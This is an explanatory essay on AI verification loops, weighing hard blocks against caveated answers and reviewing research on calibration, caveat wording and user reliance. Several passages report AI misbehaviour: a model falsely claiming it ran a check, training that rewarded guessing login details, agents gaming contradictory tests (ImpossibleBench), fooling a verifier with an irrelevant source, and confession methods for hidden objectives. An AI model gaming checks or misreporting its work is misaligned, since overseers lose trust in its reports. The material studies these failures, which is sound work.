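These thresholds apply to the chance that an answer is right after the rejections, which can be far below the generator's usual accuracy. Suppose a generator gets 90% of figures like the bridge's cost right. A judge with the error rates Iyengar measured for a single call rejects 6.9% of right answers and 49.3% of wrong ones. One rejection lowers the chance that the figure is right from 90% to 56%, so the system should withhold it.

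If the verifier instead reports that the archive is offline, and the outage has nothing to do with the figure, the chance that the figure is correct stays at 90%, and the system should deliver the figure with a caveat. But the page may have failed to open because it never existed, and a generator that invents a source may well have invented the figure too. The system can test for this by checking whether the rest of the archive is also offline.

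The survey of the reject option warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimates, as they always are in a verification loop. In the example above, overestimating *p* does more damage than underestimating it. If the system estimates *p* at 95% when it is really 70%, it delivers a plain answer worth −0.50 instead of a caveated one worth 0.20. If it makes the opposite mistake, it adds an unnecessary caveat and loses 0.05.

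### Risk and coverage

A developer can reduce this problem by measuring how often answers at each confidence level are right. These measurements produce a risk-coverage curve, where coverage is the share of tasks on which the system delivers an answer and risk is the share of delivered answers that are wrong. Systems that answer only when confident enough are called selective classifiers, as in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021).

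The table shows invented results for 100 tasks that tripped the breaker. The developer ranks the answers from most to least confident, divides them into groups of 20, and has people grade them. The last three columns give running totals if the system delivers that group and every group above it without a caveat.

| Group | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 15 |
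| 2 | 17 | 3 | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| 3 | 14 | 6 | 60% | 17% | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 25% | −20 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 100% | 36% | −80 |

If the system can only give plain answers, it should deliver the first two groups and withhold the rest. The 80% threshold has to apply to the answers being added, not to the average. Only 70% of the answers in the third group are right, so delivering them lowers the total, even though 83% of all the delivered answers would still be right at 60% coverage.

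Caveats improve the result. Delivering the first group plainly and the next two with a caveat raises the total from 20 to 29 and coverage from 40% to 60%. If costs change later, the developer can use the same curve to choose a new cut-off without any new grading.

Answers need to be graded carefully, because marking valid ones wrong makes the measured risk too high, and the system then withholds more than it should. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which studies short factual answers, notes that an answer can fail an exact-match test because the reference list lacks a valid alternative.

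### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Most public tests of language models would lead a developer to the opposite policy, which is to guess rather than admit uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual grading gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess can gain a point but not lose one, so declining is never the best choice. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

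On the 100 tripped tasks above, a system that delivers everything scores 64 points under this grading, and one that delivers only the first two groups scores 36. If each wrong answer loses 4 points, the scores become −80 and 20.

Kalai and colleagues argue that such grading also helps explain why models state falsehoods confidently, because developers tune their models to do well on these tests. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question, giving 0 for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An 80% threshold gives a penalty of 4, as in the example here. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) Graders could then vary the threshold and see whether a model declines when it should. They prove that guessing is optimal under pass-or-fail grading but do not test whether different grading would produce more honest models.

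Their scheme still doesn't score answers with a caveat, and they acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every useful response. A developer comparing policies for tasks that trip the breaker therefore has to choose scores for these answers, such as the 0.8 and −1.2 used above.

### The case for the hard block

A hard block removes that choice because the verifier's verdict is binding. In Afoud and Wu's design, a controller written in ordinary code enforces each verdict, so the generator cannot ignore a rejection and continue.

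In practice, the hard block is closer to reporting failure than to silently withholding an answer, because the user still gets some information. In one of the paper's examples, an agent is fixing a fault in how a program stores times, and the same gate rejects one edit three times. The run then stops, and the user learns which edit failed, at which level of checking, and that the patch does not apply. The design also keeps the steps that had already passed, although the pilot did not include this feature.

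A hard block lets other software rely on every delivered answer, and it also helps maintain standards over time. If the system can deliver every rejected answer with a caveat, nobody has much reason to repair a faulty check. The share of caveated answers might grow from 2% to 20% without anyone deciding to accept lower quality. A hard block stops work, so people notice the problem. A team that allows caveats can get some of the same protection by capping the share of caveated answers and investigating when the system exceeds the cap.

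The pilot provides little evidence on either side of the debate. None of its runs delivered a wrong answer, with or without verification, so it could not show how many errors a hard block prevents. In informal runs with larger models, however, Afoud and Wu saw fluent but unsupported answers, and a model judge rejected some that had passed every gate. The pilot also could not show how much correct work a hard block loses, because the system declined only when a gate detected that there was no final answer to check.

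### The case against the hard block

The main objection is the loss of correct work, such as the software fixes that the verifier blocked in Iyengar's experiment. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) gives another example. Its verifying agent, which checks proofs one step at a time, failed in three runs to validate a sound proof from Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematical research agent. It failed because the proof relied on an unstated assumption that its readers would take for granted. Even after the researchers gave the agent the assumption and a sketch of the solution, it marked one step as flawed because an online source wrote the same expansion differently. It later withdrew that objection. The paper reports that the agent often stalls on unstated conventions of this kind.

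A hard block would have withheld that proof. With a caveat naming the assumption, a mathematician could have settled the matter quickly.

A strict verifier can block most of a system's answers. *QED* (2026) describes an open-source system that tries to prove open research problems. Its verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, or 8%. That figure doesn't show how many of the other 197 were correct, and most may have been wrong, since the problems were unsolved. Checking a long proof takes an expert's time, so a strict filter may be the right choice for such problems even if it rejects a few correct proofs.

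The cost model gives a way to decide between these arguments. If a rejected answer still has a 90% chance of being right, delivering it with a caveat is better than withholding it unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than 24 times the benefit of a right one. If the chance is below 60%, a hard block is better even when the harm is only 4 times the benefit. A hard block is therefore hard to justify for a low-stakes question whose source is offline, but easy for a proof rejected for its logic.

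### Checks that a caveat cannot replace

When an AI system delivers an answer with a caveat, it leaves the reader to decide whether to rely on the answer. This works only if the reader can act on the warning before any harm occurs and has the right to accept the risk.

| What the verifier could not confirm | Can a caveat replace the check? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A figure whose source is offline | Usually | The reader can look it up later |
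| A report with one section missing | Usually | The reader can see the gap and ask for the rest |
| A draft program whose tests did not run | Often | Someone can run them before using the program |
| The user's permission to make a payment | No | Mentioning the lack of permission does not grant it |
| A safe dose of a medicine | No | The cost of a mistake is too high |
| A backup before deleting files | No | The warning arrives too late |

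The last two cases fit the cost model. For a dangerous dose, *L* is very large, so the lower threshold is close to 100%. For a deletion without a backup, *h* is 100%, because a statement made after the deletion prevents none of the harm.

An agent can't treat its confidence that a user would approve an action as permission to take it. Even if it is 99% sure that its user would approve a payment, it has no authority to make it. The person with that authority has to decide, and if nobody is available, the agent should leave the payment undone.

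However, the agent can often deliver an answer instead of taking the action. It can write a draft instead of sending an email, or list the files it would delete instead of deleting them. The person can then read the caveat on the draft or list before taking the action. The agent may also be able to do the rest of the task, as Claude Code's auto mode does when it blocks an action and nobody is there to approve it.

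### When another program uses the answer

An answer can trigger an action even when the system that wrote it takes none. Suppose an insurance program uses the bridge's cost to set a premium. A person who sees "I could not confirm the cost" can wait for the archive to return, but a program that reads only the number will use it immediately. Because the caveat prevents no harm in this case, there is no longer a band in which a caveated answer is the best choice, and the system has to choose between a plain answer and no answer. The stakes may also be higher than with a single reader, since a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

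For this reason, the default should be a hard block on any value that a program will act on without review. The system can still pass on the unverified figure if it does so in a form that the program cannot mistake for a verified one:

```
verified_cost:    none
unverified_cost:  4200000
status:           could not be checked
reason:           archive offline
```

When the system reaches its retry limit without verifying a cost, it can return the figure in `unverified_cost` and leave `verified_cost` empty. A program written to read `verified_cost` then has to stop or request help, while a dashboard that only displays figures can show `unverified_cost` with a warning. The more obvious design, a single `cost` field with a second field marking it as unverified, is riskier because an older program may ignore the second field and use the number anyway.

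Anything calculated from an unverified figure also has to be labeled unverified. If a program adds up ten costs and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. A caveat that is reasonable for each cost greatly understates the doubt about the total.

### Delivering only the part that passed

An answer often contains several claims, and the system may be able to save some of them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, describe a way to remove claims until the rest meet a chosen error target. It works as follows:

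1. A model splits each answer into separate claims and gives each a confidence score. In the most successful version, the model writes five more answers to the same question and counts how many contain the claim.
2. People label the claims in a set of sample answers as right or wrong.
3. For each sample answer, the method finds the lowest cut-off at which no wrong claim survives, there or at any stricter cut-off.
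4. The method sorts these cut-offs and chooses one that is strict enough for the required share of samples. With 49 samples and a 20% error target, it takes the 40th lowest.
5. In each new answer, the method deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cut-off and joins the rest into a shorter text.

The chance that a new answer contains no wrong claims is then at least 80%. The proof doesn't depend on how good the scores are, but with poor scores the method has to delete more and may delete everything.

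Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets. On short biographies, fewer than a third of the original answers were free of errors. With a 20% error target, the method raised that share to about 80% but removed roughly half of the claims. On maths problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about a tenth of the claims.

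The guarantee holds on average across many answers, so an individual answer may have less than an 80% chance of being correct. It also assumes that new questions resemble the samples. Tasks that trip a breaker are harder than average, so a cut-off based on ordinary tasks will probably let through too many errors. A developer who wants the guarantee to hold after a trip needs samples from tasks that tripped the breaker.

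Deleting claims can also mislead. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed several people with that name, with a note that it couldn't tell which one the user meant. After filtering, the answer described only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. The remaining claims may all have been true, but a reader looking for someone else would not know that the original answer had mentioned other people. The system should therefore disclose that it deleted claims.

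Another problem is that the filter may delete a reasoning step that a later step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims must also make sense together.

A system can also write a new answer from the evidence it has already checked. *StateRAG* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches documents in rounds. After each round, a verifier decides whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, records what is missing. When there is no budget for another round, the system passes the evidence it has accepted so far to a model that writes the answer. The system accepts a passage if it came from the source and search recorded for it, so the accepted evidence may still be insufficient to answer the question.

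In the paper's example, the question is whether Marie Curie or Albert Einstein was born first. After the first round, the system has Curie's birth year, and the verifier notes that Einstein's is missing. If the budget ran out at that point, the answering model would receive the question and the fact about Curie, but not the verifier's note. Its instructions are to give the shortest supported answer, without an explanation, and to give the best available answer if the evidence is incomplete. The user would get a name with no sign that Einstein's birth year was missing, even though the system had already recorded what a caveat would need to mention.

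The evaluation also encourages this behaviour. Niu and colleagues score a fallback answer like any other and give a missing answer zero, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. The system scored higher than the alternatives they tested, but that result doesn't show how often its fallback answers were right.

*Discover and Prove* (2026), a system for proving theorems, handles incomplete work more openly. If the model can't find a complete solution, the prompt tells it not to guess. It should give only substantial partial results that it can prove, such as an important intermediate theorem, and state clearly that the solution is partial. Because this is only an instruction to the model, a separate check still has to confirm that the partial results are sound.

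Sometimes no part of the work is worth delivering. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describe Aletheia as a loop that drafts, checks and revises solutions. Aletheia can reportedly also end by stating that it found no solution.

The option to report failure is valuable when success is rare. Aletheia solved six of the ten research problems in a test called FirstProof. But in a study of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, it solved only four open ones without human help, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). If it had submitted its best attempt at every problem, mathematicians would have had to search for those four among hundreds of plausible failures. Refuting a false proof can take days, far longer than reading a report of failure. If the report also lists the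 approaches that failed, the next person can avoid repeating them.

### What software libraries do by default

Developers often inherit their policy from the library they use. DSPy, a framework for building programs out of model calls, originally offered two commands for checking a model's output, Assert and Suggest. *DSPy Assertions* (2023) introduced both. Each retries after a failed check, up to a limit. Assert then stops the program with an error, which amounts to a hard block, while Suggest logs the failure and lets the program continue with the rejected output.

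DSPy later replaced Assert and Suggest with two modules, BestOfN and Refine. Each makes up to a set number of attempts and scores them with a function the developer supplies. BestOfN resamples, while Refine also gives the model feedback between attempts. Both return the first attempt that reaches a chosen score or, if none does, the highest-scoring one. The developer no longer has to choose between stopping and continuing, but the returned result doesn't show whether it reached the chosen score, so the program has to score it again to find out.

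In Guardrails AI, a library for validating model output, the developer chooses a failure action for each check. The table compares its main failure actions with those in DSPy, as of 2025.

| Result when a check fails | DSPy | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop with an error | Assert, after the last retry | `exception` |
| Return no answer | | `refrain` |
| Return the rejected answer and record the failure | Suggest, after the last retry | `noop` |
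| Return the best-scoring attempt | BestOfN, Refine | |
| Remove the part that failed | | `filter` |
| Correct the answer with ordinary code | | `fix` |
| Ask the model again | All four | `reask` |

Guardrails AI makes it easier to match the response to the check that failed. A developer could use `exception` for a missing permission and `filter` for an unsupported sentence in a summary. But `filter` has the same weakness as conformal factuality, since the reader may not know that anything is missing. Guardrails AI's `noop` action and DSPy's Suggest both leave a record for the developer, but the reader doesn't see it unless the developer writes code to turn it into a caveat.

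## What the caveat must say and whether readers use it

To turn a logged failure into a caveat, the developer has to decide what the reader needs to know. The reader will use the doubtful claim, check it or leave it out, and can choose sensibly with up to five pieces of information:

- which claim the system did not verify;
- whether the verifier found evidence against the claim or could not check it;
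- what the system tried, and how many times;
- how likely the claim is to be right, if the developer has a tested way to estimate that;
- what the reader can do to settle the question.

### Two caveats for the bridge

With the archive still offline, the assistant could attach the kind of warning that many products use:

> The bridge opened in 1931 and cost 4.2 million dollars. Some of this information may be inaccurate. Please verify important details.

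Or it could report what happened:

> The bridge opened in 1931, according to the city's website. I could not confirm that it cost 4.2 million dollars. The only page I found that records the cost is in a digital archive, which was offline all three times I tried it this morning. You could confirm the figure by trying the archive again later or asking the city archivist.

The first version casts the same doubt on both figures, although the year passed its check. A careful reader would check the year unnecessarily, and a hurried one would not check anything. The warning would also fit any answer the assistant gives, so it carries no information about this one. The second version doesn't question the year and identifies the one source the reader needs to check. Stating the number of attempts helps too, because the reader might reload the page after one failure but has reason to phone someone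 after three in a morning.

A contradiction needs different wording:

> I could not confirm that the bridge cost 4.2 million dollars. A city record gives 3.8 million, and I could not find out which figure is right.

A reader might reasonably use an unchecked figure in a draft, but if two figures conflict, using neither is safer until someone finds out why they differ.

### Why the program should write the facts

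The model that failed the check is a poor choice to report the failure. Joshi recorded one case in which a model claimed to have run a check when it hadn't, and found no harness that would catch such a false claim while the model was working.

A model can also invent reasons for doubt. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that the two carts have the same velocity after the collision. When the prompt told it to say it was unsure, it explained that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A developer who just tells the generator to add a caveat may get the same kind of invented reason.

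The surrounding program already has most of the facts in its log.

| Part of the caveat | Where the program gets it |
|---|---|
| The unverified claim | The verifier's verdict on each claim |
| Contradicted, incomplete or not checked | The reason code |
| Number and time of the attempts | The counter that enforces the limit |
| Chance of being right | Graded results from earlier tasks |
| What the reader can do | A fixed sentence for each reason code |

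The program can put the claim, the reason and the numbers into a template. If a model then rewrites the result to make it read more smoothly, the program should check that all three are still there.

Programs also make mistakes. Joshi's list of faults includes a status line that reported five attempts after six calls. Joshi's own harness once stored and displayed a reply as complete although the connection had closed without the usual end signal. The caveat should therefore take its attempt count from the counter that tripped the breaker, and the developer should test that the two match.

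### Confessions

A log of what the program observed doesn't show whether the model guessed a figure or ignored an instruction without saying so. The developer needs the model's own account to learn that, and OpenAI's December 2025 work on confessions is an attempt to make such accounts honest.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises work in which OpenAI's researchers trained models to produce a separate confession after the main answer. They rewarded honesty in the confession independently of performance on the task, so a model didn't lose credit for its answer by admitting that it took a shortcut. According to the summary, the method had a low false negative rate, meaning that the confessions missed little of the misbehaviour.

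As with a verifier, one error rate isn't enough, because a model that confessed to something after every answer would never miss anything, but its confessions would be useless. A confession also can't reveal a mistake the model is unaware of. If the assistant misremembers the bridge's cost, it can honestly report that it did nothing wrong.

*Split Personality Training* mentions a related method that trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The training carried over to a harder test, in which the models admitted to hidden objectives. The paper criticizes both methods for training the same weights that produce the ordinary answers, which could in theory make those answers worse. Its own method puts the honest reviewer into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is inactive while the model writes its main answer.

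In a verification loop, a confession is most useful as an addition to the log. If the model admits that it guessed the cost, the program can add that to the caveat. But the program shouldn't remove a failure it recorded just because the model confesses no problems.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

A caveat can include the chance that the claim is right, and a system has several ways to estimate it:

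- **Verifier votes.** The system can use the share of repeated checks that accepted the claim, although these can share a mistake, as Iyengar's judges did.
- **Agreement between samples.** The system can count how often the claim appears in repeated answers, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, although a model that has learned a wrong figure may repeat it every time.
- **Token probabilities.** The system reads the probability that the model assigned to its answer as it wrote it. Some providers don't expose these numbers.
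- **The model's own estimate.** The system asks the model how confident it is, and the model replies with something like "80%". This works with any model, but Steyvers and colleagues cite research that found it less accurate than reading the probabilities.

An estimate is calibrated if claims given an 80% chance turn out to be right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The developer sorts graded answers into bins by stated confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

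ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *N*) × |confidence*ₘ* − accuracy*ₘ*|

where *nₘ* is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60%, of which 22 are right. The bins are off by 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The measure ignores direction, so a timid system and an overconfident one can have the same score.

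A system can be well calibrated and still give readers no way to know which answers to doubt. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers get the same number. The AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Steyvers and colleagues found an AUC of about 0.75 for the token probabilities of GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia.

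Newer results are discouraging about models' estimates of their own confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, reports that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), judging by its title, also casts doubt on these estimates.

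Because tripped tasks are harder than average, the model's estimate is likely to be most inflated exactly where the caveat would quote it.

Past results are a better source for the accuracy rate in a caveat. Suppose the circuit breaker tripped on 200 earlier answers because a source was offline, and people later confirmed 176 of them. The developer could then have the caveat include that similar answers have been right about nine times in ten. If there were only 12 such cases and 10 were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%, so the developer should leave the number out.

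Words express confidence less precisely than numbers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% and "I'm pretty confident it's" 84%, although few writers would intend such different meanings. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But people often misread numbers too, as Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But*. Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* gives examples of both and tells designers to test them on their own users, because such expressions can backfire.

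### Keeping the caveat attached to the claim

A caveat belongs beside the claim it concerns, so that anyone who copies the claim is likely to copy the caveat too. If the unverified claim is what the reader mainly asked for, the caveat should also appear at the start of the answer.

Experiments offer little guidance on where to put a caveat. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, compared short texts with a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in plain or bold type, and no disclaimer. The 52 respondents rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and its position made no significant difference to their ratings. But respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.26 from those who saw one at the top. People evidently can't report such influence reliably, so the study doesn't settle whether placement matters.

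Even a well-placed caveat can disappear when another model rewrites the answer. Suppose the assistant is helping a second agent write a report on the city's bridges. The assistant returns the cost with its caveat, the second agent copies only the figure into a table, and a third step condenses the report to one page. The 4.2 million now appears without its caveat and looks as certain as every other number.

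Long conversations have the same weakness, because when a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can handle, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Joshi notes that free-form summaries tend to drop constraints, and recommends restoring measured facts word for word from their source. One option is to check the summary against a fixed list of required facts, including each claim's verification status, and request one repair if any are missing.

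For this to work, the status has to exist outside the text, in a record such as this:

```
claim:       bridge cost = 4,200,000 dollars
status:      could not be checked
reason:      archive offline
checks:      3
next_step:   retry the archive or ask the city archivist
```

After each rewrite, the program looks for the claim in the new text and, if it is still there, adds the caveat again from the record. Searching for "4.2 million" is easy but would miss "just over four million". A more reliable design gives each claim an identifier and requires later models to keep the identifier with the claim until the final version.

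The record also has to stay accurate despite errors in the harness. Joshi describes failures that part of the program handled locally and then stored as "completed", which made the history look free of problems. If the harness logs a tripped loop as "completed", later steps will have no indication that a caveat needs restoring.

### Whether caveats change what readers do

Kim and colleagues tested caveats on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. One group saw answers without caveats. In two other groups, half the answers opened with a caveat, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the web.

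First-person caveats raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. The general form raised it to 67.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis separated the questions the AI got wrong from those it got right.

| What the participant saw | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 64.7% | 77.9% |
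| AI answer, in the group without caveats | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group: answer without a caveat | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group: answer with a caveat | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| General group: answer without a caveat | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| General group: answer with a caveat | 48.0% | 83.1% |

In the first-person group, a caveat raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when the AI's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the answer was right. In the general group, the changes were a 15-point rise and a 12-point drop. The caveats reduced reliance on wrong answers, but nearly half the readers who saw a caveat on a wrong answer still got the question wrong, and people with no AI did better on those questions.

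The researchers assigned the caveats at random, so a caveat was no sign that an answer was wrong. It helped because it made people more careful. In the first-person group, the share who reported doing their own web search rose from 23% to 34% when an answer had a caveat. This has an awkward consequence for accurate systems. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, the average effect of a random first-person caveat, in percentage points, is

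8.4 × (1 − *p*) − 3.0 × *p*

This is positive only when *p* is below about 74%. If readers responded in the same way, caveats added at random to the answers of a system that is right 90% of the time would lower readers' accuracy by about 2 points. Caveats on answers that are right only 60% of the time would raise accuracy by about 1.5 points. These estimates are rough, but they support saving caveats for answers that failed a check.

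The same figures suggest that the thresholds in the previous section are too low. The example there assumed that a caveat leaves 30% of the harm of a wrong answer. Among Kim and colleagues' readers, a first-person caveat reduced the share who ended up wrong from 56.4% to 48.0%, which leaves about 85% of the harm. With that value, and the small loss on right answers, a caveated answer would need about a 78% chance of being right, rather than 60%, to be better than withholding the answer. A caveat that names the doubtful claim and the source might reduce the harm more, but none of the trials described here tested one.

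People who saw first-person caveats were also less willing to use the system again, with an average score of 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25 in the group without caveats. A company may therefore have a commercial reason to leave out warnings that help its users.

### Belief and decisions

Steyvers and colleagues measured belief more directly by asking participants to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. These estimates had an AUC of about 0.6, barely better than guessing, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

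Readers' confidence in an answer depended strongly on its wording. It was lowest when the answer began with "I am not sure", higher with "somewhat sure" and highest with "sure". Readers also had more confidence in longer explanations, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is a reason to keep a caveat short and link to the full log.

The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence by keeping only the cases in which a participant had happened to see a matching phrase. In those cases, readers' beliefs came closer to the truth. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the accuracy of those answers did not improve, because most participants didn't know enough to do better than the model. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer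 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, which may be why caveats improved their answers. A reader who learns that a figure is doubtful but can't check it can only use it or drop it. The last part of the caveat, which tells the reader what they can do next, may therefore matter as much as the warning.

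### Newer trials

More detail about uncertainty doesn't always lead to more checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with a small OpenAI model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a heat map that coloured individual words by their token probability.

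| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no significant change | no significant change | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no significant change | no significant change | 64.8% |

None of the three displays improved accuracy. Word-by-word colouring made people agree with the AI more often. The diagram of steps made them check less, perhaps because the checking seemed already done. One participant in that group skipped checking because the tool appeared to have summarised all the key information.

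This result suggests that a precise caveat isn't necessarily better than a vague one. However, the scores in this trial were the model's own estimates, which the researchers note are often overconfident. A statement that a particular source was offline differs because it reports an event and identifies the missing evidence, so it needs its own trial.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked for a way to get people to reject bad advice and still accept good advice. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice came unaltered, with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or without a direct answer, so participants had to work it out themselves.

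The interventions reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice. Only the plain disclaimer improved people's choices about when to follow the AI, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and gave people a worse impression of the system. When the direct answer was left out, people relied more on themselves but took much longer. In some cases, people grew more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice, so a reader's confidence is poor evidence that a caveat worked.

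### Warnings that readers stop seeing

Participants in Bo and colleagues' study each answered only four questions, so the disclaimer was still new to them. A warning under every answer for a year may not work as well, because people respond less to a notification after they have seen it often, an effect researchers call habituation.

The best evidence on whether readers use caveats comes from computer security. According to *I'm not trying to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies have found that users dismiss security and privacy notices more often than the designers would want. This may be because users get used to the notices or misunderstand them. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which tested warnings inside chatbots, recommends prioritizing serious concerns and limiting repetition. It also calls for longer studies of whether people keep paying attention once the novelty wears off.

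Some readers may also take a warning as a reason to trust the system. In Todkar's survey, one respondent felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The survey had too few respondents to show how common this is.

A caveat that follows a tripped breaker has the advantage of concerning a specific claim, and such caveats can also be rare. If 2% of answers trip the breaker, a reader who asks ten questions a day sees a caveat about once a week. If the rate climbs to 30%, readers will probably start to skip the caveats, which is another reason to cap the share of caveated answers.

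### The decline of medical disclaimers

Blanket disclaimers are disappearing from AI answers in at least one field, medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted the answers that included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

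For medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't fit the paper's results for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a disclaimer for 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. A plain average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is still a decline but a smaller one.

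The count also excluded advice to see a doctor. A model that replaced "I am not a doctor" with "see a doctor about this today" would count as having dropped its disclaimer, although the new sentence may be more useful. The study therefore shows that stock disclaimers became rare, but not whether models became less willing to flag doubtful claims. It also predates the leading models of 2026.

Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Research on habituation supports adapting the warning but not putting one on every answer. The models Sharma and colleagues tested already varied their warnings to some extent, including more disclaimers when images showed signs of disease than when they were normal.

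The speed of the change may matter most to developers. In answers about mammograms, successive versions of GPT-4o included a disclaimer 11.7% of the time in May 2024, 1.7% in August and never in November. A product that relied on the model to warn its users could have lost the warning in a model update, with no change to the product's own code. If the surrounding program adds the caveat from its own log, a new model version can't remove it in this way.

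## How agents and attackers respond to blocks and limits

In the bridge example, the assistant has so far responded to rejections by rewording its answer or writing a new one. It could also fool the verifier by citing a page about another bridge that cost 4.2 million dollars. The loop would end with an acceptance, so the breaker would never trip, and the reader would get an irrelevant source and no caveat.

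### Why an impossible check rewards cheating

Suppose a developer trains an agent on tasks where a verifier gives 1 point for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. If no honest answer can pass, the agent can score only by fooling the verifier. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so tasks like this teach the agent to fool verifiers.

Inspections can change the incentive. Let *d* be the chance that an inspection catches a dishonest pass, and *P* the points the developer then deducts. Cheating is worth, on average,

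(1 − *d*) − *dP*

Suppose an undetected dishonest pass earns 1 point, a detected one loses 0.5, and an honest failure earns 0. If inspections catch half of dishonest passes, cheating earns 0.25 points on average, which is still more than honest failure. Inspections would have to catch more than two thirds of dishonest passes to remove the advantage. The developer can also remove it while still catching only half, by letting the agent report that it can't pass the check and giving an accurate report more than 0.25 points.

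A deployed agent receives no rewards, but behaviour learned in training can carry over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that some computer-use training exercises accidentally rewarded guessing login details. Related cheating then appeared in exercises outside the training. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

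### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often agents cheat when honest work can't succeed. They took programming problems from LiveCodeBench and software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and had a model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task. There were two kinds of alteration:

- A one-off change gives a single test the wrong expected result. In one problem, the correct count is 2 and the altered test demands 3.
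- A conflicting change makes the tests demand two different results for the same input.

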